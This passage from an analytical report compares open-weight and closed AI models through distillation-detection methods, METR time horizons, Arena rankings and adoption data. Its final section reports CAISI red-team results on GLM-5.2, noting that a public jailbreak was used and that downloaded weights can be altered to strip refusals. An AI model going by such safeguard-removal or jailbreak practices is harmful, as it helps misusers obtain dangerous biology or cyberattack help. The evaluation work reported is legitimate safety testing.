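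The team also tried a test specific to o1 and o3, which use unusual typographic characters more often than other models do. Small models trained on o1's answers gave those characters a measurably higher probability. Three of Google's Gemma models did too, though the effect was weaker and the team had no reason to think they had been trained on o1's answers. The researchers call a higher probability a cue, not proof, that a model was trained this way.

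### QwQ, R1 and gpt-oss under the test

Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three models whose origins are in question, and described the results as preliminary.

The result for QwQ-32B is the most convincing. Alibaba released a preview in November 2024, before R1, and the full version in March 2025, after R1, so the preview makes a good reference. R1 ranked first among the candidates on both sets of problems, well ahead of the rest. If Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's traces, its claim to match R1 was partly a claim that a student matched its teacher. OpenThinker3, which learned from QwQ-32B, would then have learned indirectly from R1.

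For R1, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The test for unusual characters gave a difference of 0.94, about 13 times the largest value for any model that the team had deliberately trained on o1's answers. A result so far outside the normal range is more likely to come from a faulty comparison than from training on o1's answers. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model than R1, and the two may handle such characters differently for reasons unrelated to o1.

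The third result shows how misleading the method can be without a good reference. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the team had to use GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model, as the reference. The method then identified R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, both Chinese models, as the most likely teachers. OpenAI is more likely to have trained gpt-oss on reasoning similar to o1's hidden traces, which R1's visible traces happen to resemble, than to have copied DeepSeek. The researchers consider their conclusion about gpt-oss highly uncertain.

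One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the project, but the researchers were open about the result for gpt-oss and the method's weaknesses. The method itself introduces a less obvious bias because it needs the suspected model's token probabilities. These are always available with open weights but often not from closed services, so investigators can look for signs of copying much more easily in Kimi K3 than in Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

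### Combining the records with the weights

A test that also used the teacher's records could be much stronger. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) assumes that the teacher's owner has logs of the questions the suspect's developer sent to the teacher. The investigator trains two groups of small comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning about those questions and the other on ordinary reference answers. The test measures which group the suspect resembles more.

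With 50 models in each group, the test identified every distilled model and flagged none of the independent ones. The reported false-positive rate was about 2%, the lowest that 50 comparison models can establish. Training on paraphrased reasoning weakened the signal, but the test still identified those models as distilled.

The experiment was small, with a 7B teacher and 3B students, and the task was easier than in practice because the independent models had learned from reference answers, not from another model's long reasoning. If a developer trained on its own model's traces, as DeepSeek says it did, the resulting model might resemble neither the students nor the independent models. Chen and Du also acknowledge that their test assumes the suspect model was trained the same way as the comparison models, and that training enough comparison models could be expensive for the largest models.

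*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another method, which identifies questions used in distillation. A distilled model assigns a probability close to 1 to more of the tokens in its answers to those questions than in its answers to other questions. Anthropic's logs would be an obvious source of questions to test. But a positive result would show only that a developer had trained on a question, and the developer could have got the question elsewhere or had another model answer it.

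### How much distillation explains

Commentators disagreed about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that if distillation from closed American models contributed to K3, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 cast doubt on the idea that Chinese laboratories advance simply by distilling. But Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable.

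Lambert's case rests mainly on K3's quality and Moonshot's engineering. Moonshot says changes to the model's design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. Copying Claude's answers would not produce a new architecture, but a company can design an efficient model and still fine-tune it on another model's answers. The efficiency gain therefore shows that Moonshot is good at building models, but it doesn't rule out such fine-tuning. K3's high scores don't rule it out either, since a model trained on another model's answers sometimes outscores that model on particular tasks.

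The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weaknesses support the accusation that it was trained on Claude's answers. K3 is strong at general work but much weaker than the leading models at cyberattacks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced cyberattack requests, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work, and a model trained on it would have the same weakness.

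The argument is clever but not very strong. A developer that never used Claude could have the same gap if it put little effort into hacking ability, and Moonshot deliberately removed hacking data from K3's successor. Much of the gap also reflects how quickly the closed models had just improved. According to its developer, GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, later more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. If Claude's safeguards work, that improvement probably didn't come from Claude.

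Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, which also limits what Fable could have contributed. That is long enough to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, but Fable can't have had much influence on K3's architecture or pre-training. Moonshot's earlier exchanges with Claude, if Anthropic is right about them, had more time to affect K3.

It is more useful to ask how much worse, or how much later, a model would have been without its teacher than to ask what share of its ability came from distillation. Asking for a share assumes that the contributions simply add up, and this causes part of the disagreement. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that the effect of distillation depends on the model. Distillation helped a 32B model far more than reinforcement learning alone did, but the much larger R1-Zero nearly matched R1 in mathematics even though it was trained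 without worked examples. Lambert may therefore be right about K3 even if many smaller open-weight models got most of their reasoning ability from a teacher.

### What would decide it

Only the developer can run the most direct experiment. Moonshot could take the pre-trained model behind K3 and fine-tune two copies, one on all its data and one without anything that Claude wrote, graded or set as a task. If both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, the difference between their scores on unpublished tests would measure Claude's contribution at the fine-tuning stage. The experiment could cost little compared with the whole model, if K3's later stages made up as small a share of the total cost as R1's did. But Moonshot would have to admit to using Claude, or let an auditor confirm that there was no Claude data to remove.

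Anthropic could have an independent examiner apply a test like Chen and Du's to its logs and K3's weights. The weights are public, so this would not require Moonshot's cooperation. A clear positive result would show that Claude's answers had reached K3's training data, but not how much they had helped.

Outside researchers could estimate how much training on a closed model's answers raises scores by adding increasing amounts of those answers to the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3. They would measure how far its scores rose on exams and on long practical tasks. The results might not carry over to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, particularly if larger models gain less from such training.

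Changes in open-weight models' lag behind closed ones may also provide some evidence. If open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation and the American companies' new safeguards work, the lag should grow. So far it hasn't. On the index Raschka used, the lag was about a month shorter when K3.1 Pro was released than when K3 was. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the safeguards may not be working.

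## Long tasks, user votes and adoption

A company thinking of replacing Claude with Kimi K3.1 Pro cares more about whether the model can finish the same jobs than about how Moonshot trained it. Exam scores are weak evidence of this, because a job may require hundreds of steps rather than a single answer.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, measures models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

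p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. DeepSeek-R1 has a 50% horizon of 27 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 4.3 minutes, which makes b about 0.76. Its chance of success on a one-hour task is therefore about 35%.

The table compares METR's results for four open-weight models with those for closed models released at about the same time. The last column is calculated from each model's curve.

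| Open-weight model | 50% horizon | Closed model | 50% horizon | Chance on a one-hour task (open, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 27 min | o1 (December 2024) | 39 min | 35%, 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 31 min | o3 (April 2025) | 92 min | 39%, 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 45 min | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 min | 45%, 67% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 58 min | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 min | 49%, 70% |

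The horizons METR measured for R1 and o1 are too close to separate, with confidence intervals of 14 to 51 minutes for R1 and 18 to 82 minutes for o1. In the other three pairs, the closed model's horizon is about three times as long. The May 2025 update of R1 did at least as well as o3 on olympiad proofs, so similar results in mathematics did not carry over to long software tasks.

One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), puts the usual error in an individual horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. The error is somewhat smaller when comparing models, because their results are correlated. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing conclusions about open and closed models "based on just 14 samples". The objection is fair for any one pair, but three pairs with the same ratio are harder to dismiss. The three pairs are not independent, though, because the same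 tasks recur in all of them.

METR may also have underestimated the open models. It accessed the DeepSeek and Qwen models through outside hosts and spent only about one working day adapting its agent software to each, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

There is also little recent evidence. After adding K2 Thinking in November 2025, METR added eight closed models and no open-weight ones through May 2026, according to its list of updates. The closed models were also becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In the full title of METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

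### Mozilla's 4.4 months

In September 2026 Mozilla estimated from METR's data that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It found that the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times as long and was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models take to grow by that ratio:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

The same formula gives 8.7 months with the threefold ratio in METR's 2025 pairs. That agrees with a direct comparison, since K2 Thinking's horizon is close to the 54 minutes METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

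The open models may have halved their lag since then, and Mozilla estimates that their horizon doubles faster, every 3.9 months. But Mozilla cites the current version of METR's dataset, which, as the LessWrong user louismegatron points out, has no Chinese models. Mozilla also calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", so the 4.4 months is not a METR result. Because Mozilla lists Epoch AI as a source too, its agreement with Epoch's four months may not be independent confirmation.

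Mozilla also concludes that on tasks under eight hours, either an open or a closed model "does the job". METR's definition doesn't support this, because a model's time horizon depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. A company that needs the work done correctly four times out of five can't rely on it for a seven-hour task.

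louismegatron argues that users can close the gap by running a cheap open model twice. Two attempts at 50% would give a pass@2 of 75% if they were independent, but METR's results suggest that they are not. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third succeed half the time, a second attempt raises the total only from 50% to 58%.

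### What users vote for

The ranking company Arena compares models by popular vote. A user enters a request, two unnamed models respond, and the user picks the better response before learning which model produced it. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale similar to chess ratings.

On 16 July 2026 Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*, and its predecessor had ranked 18th. K3 scored 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. A 48-point lead means K3 should win about 57% of its contests with Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told Fortune (2026) that open Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones. K3's result supports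 his claim for front-end code. In Arena's broader text ranking, Axios reported only that K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

Blind votes have two advantages over fixed tests. Users bring their own requests, so developers can't train a model on the answers beforehand, and the models' names are hidden, so users can't favour a brand. But voters can miss faults that are hard to see. Someone comparing two web pages can tell which looks better and whether the buttons work, but is unlikely to notice a security flaw or code that will be hard to maintain. Voters may also reward a confident style over accuracy, as raters did in the 2023 study of ChatGPT's imitators. They are volunteers, and their requests may not resemble a company's work.

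Developers can exploit Arena too. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI developer Cohere, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies had tested many private versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use such data to train models that voters like.

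Arena replied that the study contained factual errors, that any developer could test versions privately, and that its policy on such testing was already public. This reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than it addresses the statistical problem. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above their true level by luck alone. New votes should shrink such a lead, but only after the headlines have appeared. There is no sign that K3's first place arose this way, and its lead over Fable 5 was more than twice that 20-point gain.

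These practices could help either open or closed models. Closed developers received more of the data, but the version of the open-weight Llama 4 that Meta promoted on Arena was not the one it released. Because Meta had published the weights, Arena could also test the released version, which ranked far lower.

### Who uses open models, and why

Cloutier and his co-authors at the research firm SemiAnalysis contrast R1's lack of commercial use with the coding and agentic work that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do. They also report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

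Mozilla found heavy use of open models on OpenRouter too. August 2026 was the first month on record in which an open model led the service in requests, and eight of its ten most-used models by tokens had open weights. But OpenRouter's customers are people who want to switch easily between models, and the count excludes what large firms use under contracts with Anthropic.

So open models are plainly good enough for a great deal of work. It doesn't follow that they are as good as closed ones, because buyers weigh other things:

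- **Price.** K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Axios.
- **Privacy and control.** A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patients' records there. Open Source Initiative names privacy, security and the ability to inspect and modify a model among the main reasons for adoption.
- **Licensing and access.** A permissive licence lets a company alter a model and build it into a product. Anthropic also restricts where it sells Claude, so some users of Chinese models have no free choice between the two.

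One commenter on *How far behind are open models?* had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes preferred to program with a weaker 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, because they had to supervise it closely and so kept understanding the code.

Low adoption is equally weak evidence of low ability. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's report, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this gap to the tools for deploying open models. When asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named computing costs, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 17% said the models didn't perform well enough.

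Mozilla reported in July that open models had roughly a third of usage but 4% of revenue. If both shares describe the same market, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of use. Customers presumably think they get something for the extra money, at least on some tasks. But competition among hosts pushes down the price of an open model however good it is, and a company that runs one itself pays no model developer.

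### Whether closed models are more robust

Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models have tended to be "more robust and generally useful than similarly scoring open models", which is one explanation of what the extra money buys. He seems to use "robust" to mean that a model keeps performing well when a user gives it one unfamiliar problem after another. He expects closed models to dominate as assistants for office workers, and open ones to spread in repetitive, automated tasks.

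Lambert gives two main reasons. Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmark scores, because they need to be seen keeping up in order to raise money and win users. And closed developers can learn from the people who use products such as Claude Code every day, perhaps by training directly on their feedback. Lambert used to build open models at Ai2, so he has no obvious motive to disparage them.

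K3 beats Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined benchmark score, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to public benchmarks, which developers can imitate in training. The first reason concerns the software around the model, so the staff's preference is only partly evidence about the model itself.

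Open models also appear to lag further behind on unusual tasks. WeirdML is a set of unfamiliar machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that 11 months after o1-preview appeared, no open model had caught up with o1's advance on WeirdML. The longer lags on private tests and GLM-5.2's poor result on PortBench are consistent with this pattern, although faulty hosting could explain part of the lags on private tests.

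The evidence since K3 is more mixed. K3 came second only to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks, according to a finding quoted by Willison (2026). It scored 732 points more than Kimi K2.6. If the points work like chess ratings, K3 would win about 98% of contests between the two. A model trained narrowly for public benchmarks would be unlikely to improve that much on a private one. On a related test of professional work, though, Mozilla lists Fable 5 as 92 points ahead of K3, so by the same calculation Fable 5 would win about 63% of contests against it.

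Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes K3 as much more reliable on long tasks than the open models the firm had tested before. K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches, whereas GLM-5.2 had often stalled early. K3 solved none of the tasks in a harder set. Since this comparison was with other open models, it shows that open models are becoming more robust, not that they have caught up with closed ones.

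Closed models can also differ in usefulness by more than their scores suggest. SemiAnalysis found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on its benchmarks without giving users a better experience. Robustness may therefore depend more on the developer than on whether it publishes the weights. Lambert's claim looks right for 2025 but unproven for the best open models since July 2026.

A proper test would start with pairs of open and closed models that score the same on public benchmarks. The researcher would first retest the models on those benchmarks, because a model that matched its rival by luck will do worse on almost any new test. Programmers would then bring tasks from their own work, and software would randomly assign each task to one of the two models, using the same harness and hiding the models' names. The researcher would record how many tasks succeeded and how much time people spent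 on corrections. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 75% would take about 1,100 tasks per model. A company with thousands of programmers could run a trial of that size more easily than a university could.

### Equal ability, different safeguards

Two equally capable models can also differ in what they will help with. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 found that it scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, a test that includes biology. But on CAISI's private set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

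GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose.

CAISI scored the biology answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much real help a malicious user would get. A biologist with a legitimate question might count the extra answers as an advantage. CAISI also compared whole systems. It tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets, including separate classifiers where the developer used them, but ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more.

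For open weights, however, the downloaded model is the relevant one, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 can leave out external filters and alter the weights to remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.
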